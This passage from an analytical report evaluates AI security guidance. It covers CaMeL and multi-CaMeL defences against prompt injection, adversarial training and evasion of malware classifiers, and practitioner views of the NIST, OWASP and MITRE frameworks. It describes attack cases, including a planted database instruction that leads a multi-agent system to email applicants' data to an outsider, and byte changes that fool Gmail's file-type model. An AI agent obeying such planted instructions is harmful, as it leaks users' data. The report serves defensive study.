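CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines these labels with the dual LLM and plan-then-execute patterns. Suppose the owner tells the email assistant, "Find my accountant's address in my mail and send her the latest invoice."

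1. A "privileged" model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the address, finds the invoice and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires reading an email, the interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model that has no tools.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. The interpreter stores it with a label that records which email it came from, and never shows it to the privileged model.
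4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If invoices may go only to known contacts and the address came from a stranger's email, it blocks the message or asks the owner.

Plan-then-execute alone can't prevent an attack in which the program is correct but someone has planted a false address. The labels and the policy deal with this attack.

#### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks at "comparable task performance". In the AgentDojo comparison above, however, the agent completed 53.6% of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 83.0% with no defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent and took 2.5 times as long as their own filters on two groups of tasks. They were promoting a rival defence, and they took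 CaMeL's task scores from published results because they couldn't fully reproduce them, so the size of the gap in task completion is uncertain.

More recent tests also found that CaMeL substantially reduces how many tasks models complete. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tried it with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents work on together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If stronger models continue to be less affected, the reduction will shrink as models improve.

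Much of the difficulty arises because the privileged model has to write its program before the data is read. It needs a description of the form each tool's output will take, which Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add to every tool's description. Requests such as "Do what Anna's email asks" still don't fit the design. Companies also have to write and update the policies.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

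CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program. Several attacks remain possible within that limit:

- **False content.** The quarantined model can still produce a misleading summary or report the wrong invoice total.
- **Choice of branch.** If the program includes "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder", a planted sentence can make the invoice look overdue. The attacker can't invent an action but can trigger one that the program already contains.
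- **Missing policies.** Without a suitable policy, the program may send the right file to the wrong person. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests with no policies, so their security results concern added steps only.
- **A contaminated request.** CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, including an attacker's text that the user has pasted in.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent retrieved the data safely. The coordinating agent put the summary into a message to the third agent, which treated the entire message as a trusted request, so it sent the summary as asked but also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

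They also proved that in any such system where one agent can pass on a tool's output, at least one possible user request lets untrusted data decide another agent's actions. A company that splits its assistant into a reader and an actuator, as advised, should therefore check what passes between the two.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter refuses to put anything derived from a tool into it. The other carries data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model:

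| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% |

Results varied widely between models. Without any defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might well succeed against GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed, but multi-CaMeL's score of zero is more credible than such scores usually are, because its interpreter enforces the separation. An attacker would need to find a fault in the software rather than better wording. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

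### Which recommendations the tests support

| Recommendation | Found in | Support from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tools and permissions the task doesn't need | OWASP, BSI, NIST, ETSI | Strong, except where the task needs a dangerous tool |
| Keep untrusted text away from the model that plans actions | NIST, BSI, the five-country guidance | Strong for actions, weak for what the model reports |
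| Ask a person to approve risky actions | OWASP, MITRE, the five-country guidance | Plausible but unmeasured, and weaker if requests are frequent |
| Train the model against attacks | NIST, MITRE, Google | Mixed: good on fixed attacks, weaker on adaptive ones |
| Filter inputs | OWASP, Google, the five-country guidance | Weak against adaptive attackers, useful against crude attacks |
| Tag untrusted text or add warnings to the prompt | OWASP, BSI, the NCSC | Weak |
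| Rely on any one filter, prompt or trained model as a complete fix | None of these frameworks | None |

The evidence supports OWASP's advice to design for a compromised model. Google's entry for prompt injection lists only filters and training, which the evidence supports poorly. The most detailed advice isn't always the best supported. Several guides explain how to add tags, which takes a developer a few minutes, while CaMeL requires a special interpreter and a set of policies.

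Many frameworks recommend combining several defences, but the evidence for this is mixed. Deep and colleagues tested all their defences except the output filter together against 5,000 attacks. Only 23 caused a leak, and none revealed a complete secret, although each defence had eventually failed badly on its own. Nasr and colleagues used stronger attacks and also got past combinations of filters. Combining weak defences seems to make attacks take more time and resources, which is useful if someone is watching the logs and can respond, but is a poor reason to give an assistant more permissions.

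The recruiting assistant benefits least from these defences. CaMeL could keep a candidate's score from triggering an email, but it couldn't make the score fair. Filters and training are the only technical defences that apply directly to the score, and adaptive attackers have beaten both, so the recruiter still needs to check each CV.

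## How well the recommended evasion defences work

Removing permissions is the best-supported defence against prompt injection, but it does little for a file classifier, which has almost no permissions to remove. The classifier's owner has to make its verdicts harder to change or make a wrong verdict less harmful. NIST, OWASP, MITRE and Google all recommend adversarial training to make verdicts harder to change. Tests on images show that it partly works but has serious drawbacks. These tests are a poor guide to how well it works on malware, where attackers can make much larger changes.

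### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it learns, until its average loss on the training examples is low. The loss L measures error, and it grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside this calculation. For a model f with parameters θ, examples x with correct labels y, and changes d of size at most e, the developer tries to solve

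minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over |d| ≤ e of L(f(x + d), y) ]

The inner part finds the allowed change that hurts the model most, and the outer part finds the parameters that make this worst case least bad. Suppose a developer compares two versions of the file classifier on one malicious file and two altered copies of it:

| Version | Loss on the original | Loss on copy 1 | Loss on copy 2 | Worst loss |
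|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training would prefer A, which does better on the original. Adversarial training would prefer B.

An image has too many possible changes to test them all. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual shortcut. The software starts with a small random change, calculates which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, moves every pixel slightly that way, and trims any change that exceeds the limit e. It typically repeats these adjustments ten times, and the model then learns from the altered image with the correct label. Because the search is approximate, a better attack may still find a change it missed.

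The ten steps make each round of training take nine times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, using 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ computing operations. They estimate that reaching human performance by scaling up current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than ordinary training.

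Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on normal inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Across four tests, the average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. About half of the comparisons used a similar design, but the exact matches gave a similar range, 4.0 to 14.0 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every match was exact and the average loss was 8.5 points. If a file classifier lost that much accuracy on harmless files, it would raise 850 extra false alarms per 10,000 harmless files.

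### The best results on images

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The top model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, classifies 93.68% of normal images correctly and 73.71% of images under attack. An ordinary model classifies 94.78% of normal images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Bartoldson's model dates from 2024 and was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

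The leaderboard omits the model from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues that reports 74.97% accuracy under the same attack and 95.76% on normal images. With or without that model, the best classifiers get about a quarter of these images wrong under attack.

Progress has slowed. Debenedetti and colleagues report that accuracy on attacked images rose from 44% to 71% over the six years to 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues predict it will level off near 90%. In their small study, people rejected the original label for about 10% of the attacked images because the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show. To get a perfect score at this attack size, a model would therefore have to agree with some labels that no longer fit.

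A model's score depends largely on the size of the attack. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report that one of their CIFAR-10 models gets 91.74% right when the attack size is limited to 2/255 and 72.03% when the limit is 8/255, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either number.

The way of measuring size matters too. The tests above limit the change to each colour value separately. Others limit the total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Huang and colleagues tested two ImageNet models both ways:

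| Model | Normal images | Each value changed by up to 4/255 | Total distance up to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.30% | 56.42% | 47.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.86% | 55.53% | 55.81% |

ConvNeXt-B does slightly better than the other model on the first attack and much worse on the second. The developers had trained both models against the first attack. A buyer who saw only those results would choose ConvNeXt-B without knowing that it is much weaker against the second. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, runs attacks under three distance measures to expose such failures.

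### What a certified radius guarantees

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, offers a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. In its simplified two-class form, the defender draws the noise for each number from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the winning answer has probability p under the noise, no change with a total distance below

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

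can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share p of the values below it. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because the noise blurs the difference between the original and the altered input. At worst, a change of distance r reduces the winning answer's share of the votes from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s). In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves the winning answer with at least 75% of the votes. A change of 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%, and the answer might change.

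More noise can shrink the radius by making the model's predictions less consistent. If doubling s to 1.0 lowers p to 0.7, the radius falls to 0.52. The defender also has to estimate p cautiously from a sample, which means running the model many times for each input. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences are often slow, or less robust to actual attacks than adversarially trained models.

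A radius of 0.64 also covers only small changes when they are spread across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1, so an attacker who spreads the 0.64 evenly can change each value by about 3/255. The leaderboard's attack can change each value by up to 8/255, which gives a total distance of up to 1.74, well outside the guarantee.

#### Why pixel distance is the wrong measure for malware and fraud

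Altered malware, unlike an altered image, doesn't have to look the same to a person. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it behaves maliciously. Attackers already encrypt or rewrite large parts of their programs. Counting changed bytes can help a tester compare two defences, but attackers don't have to keep that number small.

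Fraud data has a similar problem. A fraudster can easily split one payment of €9,000 into ten smaller ones, although this changes the data a lot. She can't make a new account five years old, however small that change would be in the data. A useful guarantee would cover the changes she can make easily.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) takes this approach. It reports that an earlier use of randomised smoothing on Windows malware significantly lowered the detector's accuracy, and it instead uses a monotonic detector, in which adding a feature can never lower the malware score. The attack that disguised malware by adding imports would therefore fail against such a detector. However, the detector can't count any feature as evidence that a file is harmless, because adding that feature would then lower the score. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who remove or replace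 features.

### Defences that hinder the attacker's search

Several other recommended defences leave adversarial examples in place and try to make them harder to find, but their record is poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that disrupt the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out which small changes will raise the model's loss. The paper's attacks got past seven of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. NIST's taxonomy records similar failures among detectors and later defences.

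OWASP's AI Exchange still lists a broken method, k-winners-take-all, among common designs for evasion-robust models. The method changes how a network passes on signals. OWASP does warn that determined attackers can beat these designs. On RobustBench, a k-winners-take-all model correctly classifies 18.5% of attacked images in the standard test and 7.4% under stronger attacks.

The standard test, AutoAttack, can also overstate how robust a good model is. MeanSparse, a method that filters a network's internal signals, scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, enough for first place. An attack adapted to the filter reduced the score to 73.10%, which puts it second.

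**Input transformations** such as compression or added noise disrupt the precise changes an attacker makes to an input. OWASP acknowledges that an attacker who works only from the model's outputs doesn't need gradients and so avoids part of the defence. Huang and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have also beaten methods that use an image generator to clean the input. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness when the model runs, because they often fail against adaptive attacks and take a lot of computation to test properly. A team that adopts such a defence will have to run its own tests.

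**Detection of adversarial inputs** has the same weakness as a filter for prompt injection, since an attacker can design an input that fools both the detector and the classifier. OWASP describes anomaly detection as often ineffective against evasion, though it may work better against visible patches on an image.

**Hiding confidence scores** keeps an attacker from seeing whether her changes are bringing her closer to evading detection. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested attacks on seven Android malware detectors with their scores hidden. The attack software received only each detector's verdict, and used reinforcement learning to work out how to modify a file and when to submit it. The attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. Hiding the scores may have slowed the attacks, but it didn't protect these detectors.

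**Query limits** look weaker after the same study, because what the software learned on one detector carried over to other files and other detectors.

**Ensembles** combine several models. MixedNUTS, an entry on RobustBench, combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one and correctly classifies 95.19% of normal images and 69.71% of attacked ones. A similar robust model on its own gets 93.25% and 70.69%. In this case the ensemble recovered some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training but added no robustness.

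Adversarial training has better support than these five, including for malware. Detectors trained on *REPLICANT*'s attacks resisted a wider range of attacks than detectors trained with earlier methods. The protection therefore depends on which attacks are used in training, which is consistent with OWASP's warning that adversarial training may not carry over to new attacks.

### What attackers do in practice

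Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that much of the research on adversarial examples addresses the wrong threat. They write that actual attackers use simple tactics, so practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They want researchers to describe attackers more precisely and to consider what an attack costs.

Most known evasions used simple methods. The people who fooled ID.me wore masks and wigs, and the phishing pages that confused a commercial detector contained cropped or blurred images. Spammers with enough patience can find words that don't trigger a filter, without using any mathematics. Public tests of deployed spam and fraud filters are much harder to find than tests of malware detectors, so people outside the companies that run these filters can't tell how often such tricks work.

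The case against gradient-attack defences is strongest for systems that inspect network traffic for intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't normally see such a model's gradients or send it queries. It considers simple changes made without that access to be the practical threat, and considers most defences against gradient attacks resource-intensive for little benefit.

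The lack of known gradient attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful evasion raises no alarm. *REPLICANT* also showed that attackers can be sophisticated without using gradients. But Apruzzese and colleagues have a good point about defences even if some attackers compute gradients. Training a face recognition model to withstand a 3% change in each colour value gives no assurance that it will withstand an attacker wearing a wig.

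Results on research detectors are also a poor guide to how commercial products perform. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used several programs that generate altered malware. Those trained to fool EMBER, a detector widely used in research, were effective at lowering its scores. Most of the ten leading antivirus products held up well against the altered files, although some of the 70 engines then on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. Buyers of file classifiers therefore can't assume that published attack success rates apply to their product, which may be more or less vulnerable.

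### The Gmail study

The most informative recent test of a deployed system is by Nasr and colleagues, who worked with Google on Gmail's malware detection. Gmail first compares an attachment with known malware. It then uses a model called Magika, along with other tools, to identify the file's type and choose a specialised scanner. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, Gmail may send it to a scanner that can't detect malicious PDFs, so the attacker doesn't need to craft a PDF that the PDF scanner would miss.

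Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters, so the researchers could compute the model's gradients exactly. They first tested 1,130 files of 113 types without requiring the files to still work, and changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. When they kept the files working, in a test on seven common formats, the same success rate took 13 bytes, and every file eventually fooled the model.

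With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF to one of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. The conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed and had removed its file extension. They removed the extension because Gmail appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" straight to the right scanner, a simple rule that protected against an attack the model could not stop.

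The researchers then looked for a defence, assuming that Google would keep the new model's parameters secret:

- **Retraining the same model.** An attacker who trained one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. With more substitutes, the attack became nearly as effective as one on the real model.
- **Using a different architecture.** This reduced the success rate further, but attackers could recover some of the loss by training varied substitutes.
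- **A defence of their own**, which also relies on the defender keeping certain information secret. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

Google has deployed the last of these in Gmail. It is a large improvement, but with a 20% success rate per attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have an 89% chance of getting at least one file past Magika. Most common formats also leave room to change more than 1,000 bytes, so an attacker could change far more than 50. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system. That is reasonable for one component among several, since a misrouted file still has to get past the others.

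The study partly answers Apruzzese and colleagues. Computing gradients was easier here than writing malware that the PDF scanner would miss, because anyone could download Magika. But the weakness was in how Gmail used Magika, which Magika's developers had never presented as robust against attack. Testing only the malware scanners would not have revealed this weakness.

### Turning "use adversarial training" into a test

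A team told only to "use adversarial training" still has to decide which attack to train against, how large a change to allow and what result is good enough. OWASP's entry gives an example attack method for generating the training samples and warns about cost and overfitting, but it specifies no attack size or pass mark. To measure robustness, it suggests trying "minor input deviations" using open-source tools. That suits images, but a malware detector could pass such a test and still fail against an attacker who rewrites half the file.

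MITRE's entry has less detail than OWASP's, and NIST deliberately leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool that ranks possible attacks by risk. A system's owner answers questions about a particular attacker, such as how easily that person could alter the model's inputs, and the tool combines the answers with success rates from published studies. The ranking is a sensible starting point, though any unrealistic assumptions in those studies carry over to it.

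The owner of a file classifier would need a specification closer to the second column below than to the usual image test.

| Decision | Typical image test | Test for a file classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Everything about the model | Its verdicts, and any similar model available to the public |
| What she may change | Each colour value, by up to 8/255 | Anything, provided the malware still works |
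| How hard she tries | A standard set of attacks | A set number of queries and days, with knowledge of the defences |
| What counts as a pass | A high rank on a leaderboard | A minimum share of altered malware caught, at a fixed rate of false alarms |

The pass mark should depend on what happens to the files the classifier misses. Suppose a company receives 240 deliberately altered malicious files a year and opens every attachment in a sandbox, which stops 90% of the malware that the classifier misses. If the company can tolerate one infection a year, the classifier may miss at most 1 ÷ (240 × 0.1), or about 4%, of the altered files, so the pass mark is about 96%.

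If the classifier were as weak as the Android detectors in *REPLICANT*'s tests, it would miss 78.8% of the files, and the company could expect about 19 infections a year. With the same classifier, a better sandbox that stopped 99% of the missed files would reduce this to about two. For a company that bought its classifier and can't retrain it, improving the sandbox is probably a better use of money.

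## How useful practitioners find the frameworks

A control that works in tests doesn't help practitioners who can't find it or follow its instructions. Few researchers have asked practitioners about this. The available surveys mostly measure adoption or concern, and the most detailed feedback comes from people who chose to comment on a single NIST draft.

### Which frameworks security teams use

NIST's AI RMF appears to be the most widely adopted framework. IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 61% of organisations are aligning with it and 66% have a separate AI policy. "Aligning" could mean anything from naming the framework in a policy to carrying out all four of its functions, so a company could truthfully claim it without checking whether its email assistant needs to be able to send mail.

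Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cite a 2025 HiddenLayer report in which 61% of organisations deploying AI had no dedicated security strategy for it. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, and the two figures come from different samples, but they are compatible because an organisation can have a governance framework without a plan for dealing with attacks.

The AI RMF also came first in an informal poll on Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs* page, with 50% of the vote. MAESTRO, a threat modelling framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, got 20%, and Google's SAIF, OWASP's guide and ATLAS got 10% each. All the results are multiples of ten, so as few as ten people may have voted.

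In the main poll on the same page, 169 participants chose the OWASP risks that concerned them most. Insecure output handling came first with 40%. Only 13% chose prompt injection, in contrast to the vote that put it at the top of OWASP's own list. The poll's options match OWASP's first list, from 2023, so the answers may be years old. Participants who chose insecure output handling may also have had prompt injection attacks in mind, since an injected instruction often does its damage through unsafe handling of the model's output, as in EchoLeak.

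According to Huang and colleagues, who studied AI programming tools, Microsoft's Security Response Center cites OWASP's ranking when it recommends isolating untrusted input and blocking outgoing data. The center also calls indirect injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents. This conflicts with the low count in public databases and supports the suspicion that those databases miss many attacks.

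Two other surveys suggest that many teams are poorly prepared whatever framework they use. SANS Institute's *SEC536* page (2026) announces a survey of 536 cybersecurity and IT respondents, which found that governance and staffing had not kept up with the adoption of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that most organisations are unsure whether they can secure their AI systems and blame skills gaps and a limited understanding of AI-specific risks. SANS sells training, so it stands to gain from reporting a shortage of skills. If the finding is right, though, clearer framework documents will be of limited help.

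### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile has attracted the most direct feedback. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, the draft received more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that NIST held in January 2026 for people from government, industry and academia. NIST wrote the summaries of both the comments and the workshop, so they show which points it considered important. People who comment on a NIST draft are also more likely than most to want such a document.

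According to NIST, workshop participants supported the profile. They wanted help implementing it, especially for smaller organisations, and examples of how to use it. They also asked NIST not to make the guidelines too specific, because the technology changes quickly. Many said they found AI systems difficult to test.

NIST could satisfy both requests by keeping the profile general and putting the details in its planned overlays for SP 800-53. But according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the overlays will assume that an organisation has a company-wide security programme, an explicit risk tolerance, and familiarity with both the SP 800-53 controls and NIST's general Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI RMF. The small organisations that most need help with implementation are the least likely to have all of these.

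#### The dispute over priorities

Commenters found the draft's three priority ratings unclear, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first working session. They asked for better definitions, different names, an extra level, and an explanation of how NIST had chosen the ratings. NIST would prefer to remove the ratings.

NIST has some good reasons. Priorities vary between industries and may soon be out of date, and a low rating could make it harder for a security team to get money for something its company badly needs. For example, the draft's low rating for incident response plans would not help a manager prepare for a hijacked email assistant.

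However, the themes NIST lists from the comments are requests to improve the ratings, not to drop them. NIST's project overview says that chief information security officers are already busy and "could benefit from prioritization". Without ratings, the owner of an email assistant would have 106 outcomes and no indication that limiting permissions matters more than reading journals. A better compromise would be to set priorities for a few example systems, which would also provide the use cases participants requested.

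#### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

Commenters also objected to this phrase, which NIST uses wherever it found nothing specific to AI. They called it ambiguous and pointed out that language models face problems, including prompt attacks, that go beyond standard controls. NIST prefers to replace it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified."

The new phrase is clearer, but it doesn't help where NIST has overlooked something. NIST also considered a definition under which organisations would apply existing safeguards to an AI system's "output and action channels". For the email assistant, those channels would include the command that sends mail. This definition would be more useful than the one NIST prefers, in which it simply calls the existing security programme sufficient.

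#### Roles and format

Other commenters wanted to know which tasks belong to developers, deployers and users. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the third session favours adding roles to the profile, though NIST worries that assigning a role to every outcome could make the document rigid and complicated. Adding roles is worth some complication, because the buyer of a file classifier needs to know which tasks the vendor is responsible for.

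NIST also plans to publish a spreadsheet with the final version, because readers asked for tables they could sort and filter. The spreadsheet will save time, but it can't make up for gaps in the content, such as the draft's sparse advice on prompt injection.

#### Other requests

The Hacking Policy Council, whose members include people who test AI systems for weaknesses, wants NIST to separate security risks from broader problems such as bias and hallucination, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The distinction helps testers decide whether a wrong answer counts as a security failure.

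NIST also asked for information about the security of AI agents. One reply, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), came from FDD, a Washington think tank rather than a company's security team. FDD argues that SP 800-53 assumes a log can trace each action to a particular actor, which becomes difficult when agents create other agents. It asks NIST to add procedures for testing prompt injection to SP 800-53A, the companion document for assessors, to speed up the overlays for agents, and to publish interim advice for agencies that can't wait.

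FDD claims that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been allowed to do, but it gives no count of failures to support this. The claim fits the test results for prompt injection, which supported limiting permissions.

### CoSAI on the gap between frameworks and practice

CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) is more critical of the existing frameworks. Its contributors work for companies including Google, Amazon, Cisco and PayPal, and CoSAI's board approved it in July 2025. The paper describes the gap between frameworks and implementation as the most pressing challenge for organisations, and says that those following NIST's guidance understand their risks but often struggle to reduce them.

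CoSAI is more positive about OWASP's Top 10 for language models, which it says gives organisations advice on prompt injection and excessive agency that they can act on immediately. But it says the list leaves out other kinds of AI and fits poorly with company-wide risk management. It finds that ATLAS describes attacks well but offers few countermeasures.

These are the contributors' judgements, and CoSAI cites no survey or interviews to support them. The criticism of ATLAS is also partly out of date, since MITRE's July 2026 release contains 37 mitigations and a detailed procedure for red-team exercises. CoSAI also has commercial interests, because several members sell security products, which the paper says companies "urgently need".

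Still, CoSAI identifies a real problem. It finds documents with advice for boards ("establish AI governance") and others with advice for engineers ("implement gradient masking"), but nothing that connects the two. It wants "translation layers" that would turn general policy into specific technical work.

Gradient masking is a poor example, because it is the kind of defence that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* discredited in 2018. A company could correctly translate its policy into gradient masking and still have a classifier that is easy to fool, so translation helps only if the resulting control works.

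CoSAI's advice on incidents is more practical. It warns that a response team can't deal with prompt injection by isolating an infected computer or blocking an internet address. The team may have to restrict access to the model, filter its output and save the prompts and responses as evidence. It then has to work out which decisions the model influenced while under attack. For the recruiting assistant, that would mean finding every candidate whose score might be wrong. For the email assistant, the team can also revoke its permission to send mail.

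### What practitioners know about the attacks

A framework's usefulness also depends on what its readers already know. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni message board. Those with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a machine learning background made no clear difference.

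The sample is too small to establish this. The researchers made six comparisons between background and concern, and the two for security gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. A common correction for six comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only one result, for a background in privacy, meets it.

Eight of the 12 had worked with neural networks, and seven of these knew convolutional networks, a type often used for images. Only four of the eight thought such networks might have security problems, although researchers had been publishing attacks on them for about a decade. Kakkad and colleagues infer that engineers need more security education, but none of their five hypotheses concerns a particular framework.

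They also summarise three older and larger studies:

- Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems.
- Boenisch and colleagues, who studied 72 participants, found low awareness of security and privacy threats because practitioners gave priority to making their systems work.
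- Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified a lack of exposure to attacks and related tools as a main obstacle.

This work predates most of the current guidance, so it can't show whether the guidance has helped. But the problem seems to persist. NIST notes in its project overview that cybersecurity and AI practitioners share little training and use different terms.

Short entries are risky because security managers and machine learning engineers may each need a document to explain what the other already knows. A security manager who has never trained a model will learn little from MITRE's note that hardened models are harder to evade, and an engineer who can train one may never have set up a read-only login.

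### Researchers' appraisals and their rival methods

Researchers who criticize the frameworks often propose their own. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz list a "key limitation" for each of seven existing approaches. They call the AI RMF non-prescriptive and Google's SAIF vendor-specific, and note that ATLAS has no assessment steps and that OWASP's list covers only language models. They list no limitation for their own method, STRIDE-AI, in that comparison, but later in the paper they acknowledge that it doesn't cover attacks that combine text with images or other media, that it relies heavily on the analyst's judgement, and that they tried it on only one chatbot.

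Other papers also find fault with existing frameworks and offer an alternative. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) finds that the AI RMF offers limited guidance on monitoring a system in use, then proposes a framework that includes continuous monitoring. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) praises OWASP's practicality and clarity but presents its own categories as more systematic. Chang and colleagues write that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each cover "only slices" of the problem, and offer Cisco's framework as the remedy.

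The most elaborate alternative is by Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. They compare eight existing approaches with their own and rate the AI RMF as highly dependent on the assessor's judgement and ATLAS as moderately dependent. Their concern is that two assessors can examine the same system and reach different conclusions. Their method works as follows:

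1. An assessor examines evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 to 3.
2. The software combines these scores into a strength for each ATLAS mitigation.
3. Fixed rules turn the strengths into a rating from 0 to 3 of how feasible each attack technique is.
4. The report links each rating to the evidence behind it.

The last step would help an auditor, because anyone who disputes a rating can trace it to a particular file. But the method still depends on judgement, since a person assigns the scores and people decided which controls count towards which mitigation.

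Huang, Halak and Kang tried the method on five open-source projects. In one experiment, they gave selected controls the top score and repeated the assessment. The overall index fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another. They had already proved that a stronger control can never make an attack look more feasible, so the index could not have risen. The experiment involved no attacks, and a correctly installed injection filter could earn a high score even if an attacker could easily get past it.

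Despite their different interests, these researchers and CoSAI agree that the AI RMF is too general to act on, that ATLAS is better at describing attacks than at guiding a defence, and that OWASP's list is practical but narrow. Their agreement is more persuasive than any one comparison table, since the makers of each table rate their own method best. It is also consistent with the 2025 audit, which found that the AI RMF's most common fault was missing instructions.

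### What each framework offers against each attack

The table below applies four of the six questions for actionable guidance. "Partly" means the text mentions the matter but omits something a defender needs, or covers the attack only under a more general heading.

| Framework | Injection: named | Control | Test | Limits | Evasion: named | Control | Test | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
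| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Google SAIF | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NIST taxonomy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| NIST AI RMF with Generative AI Profile | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
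| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| BSI guide (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
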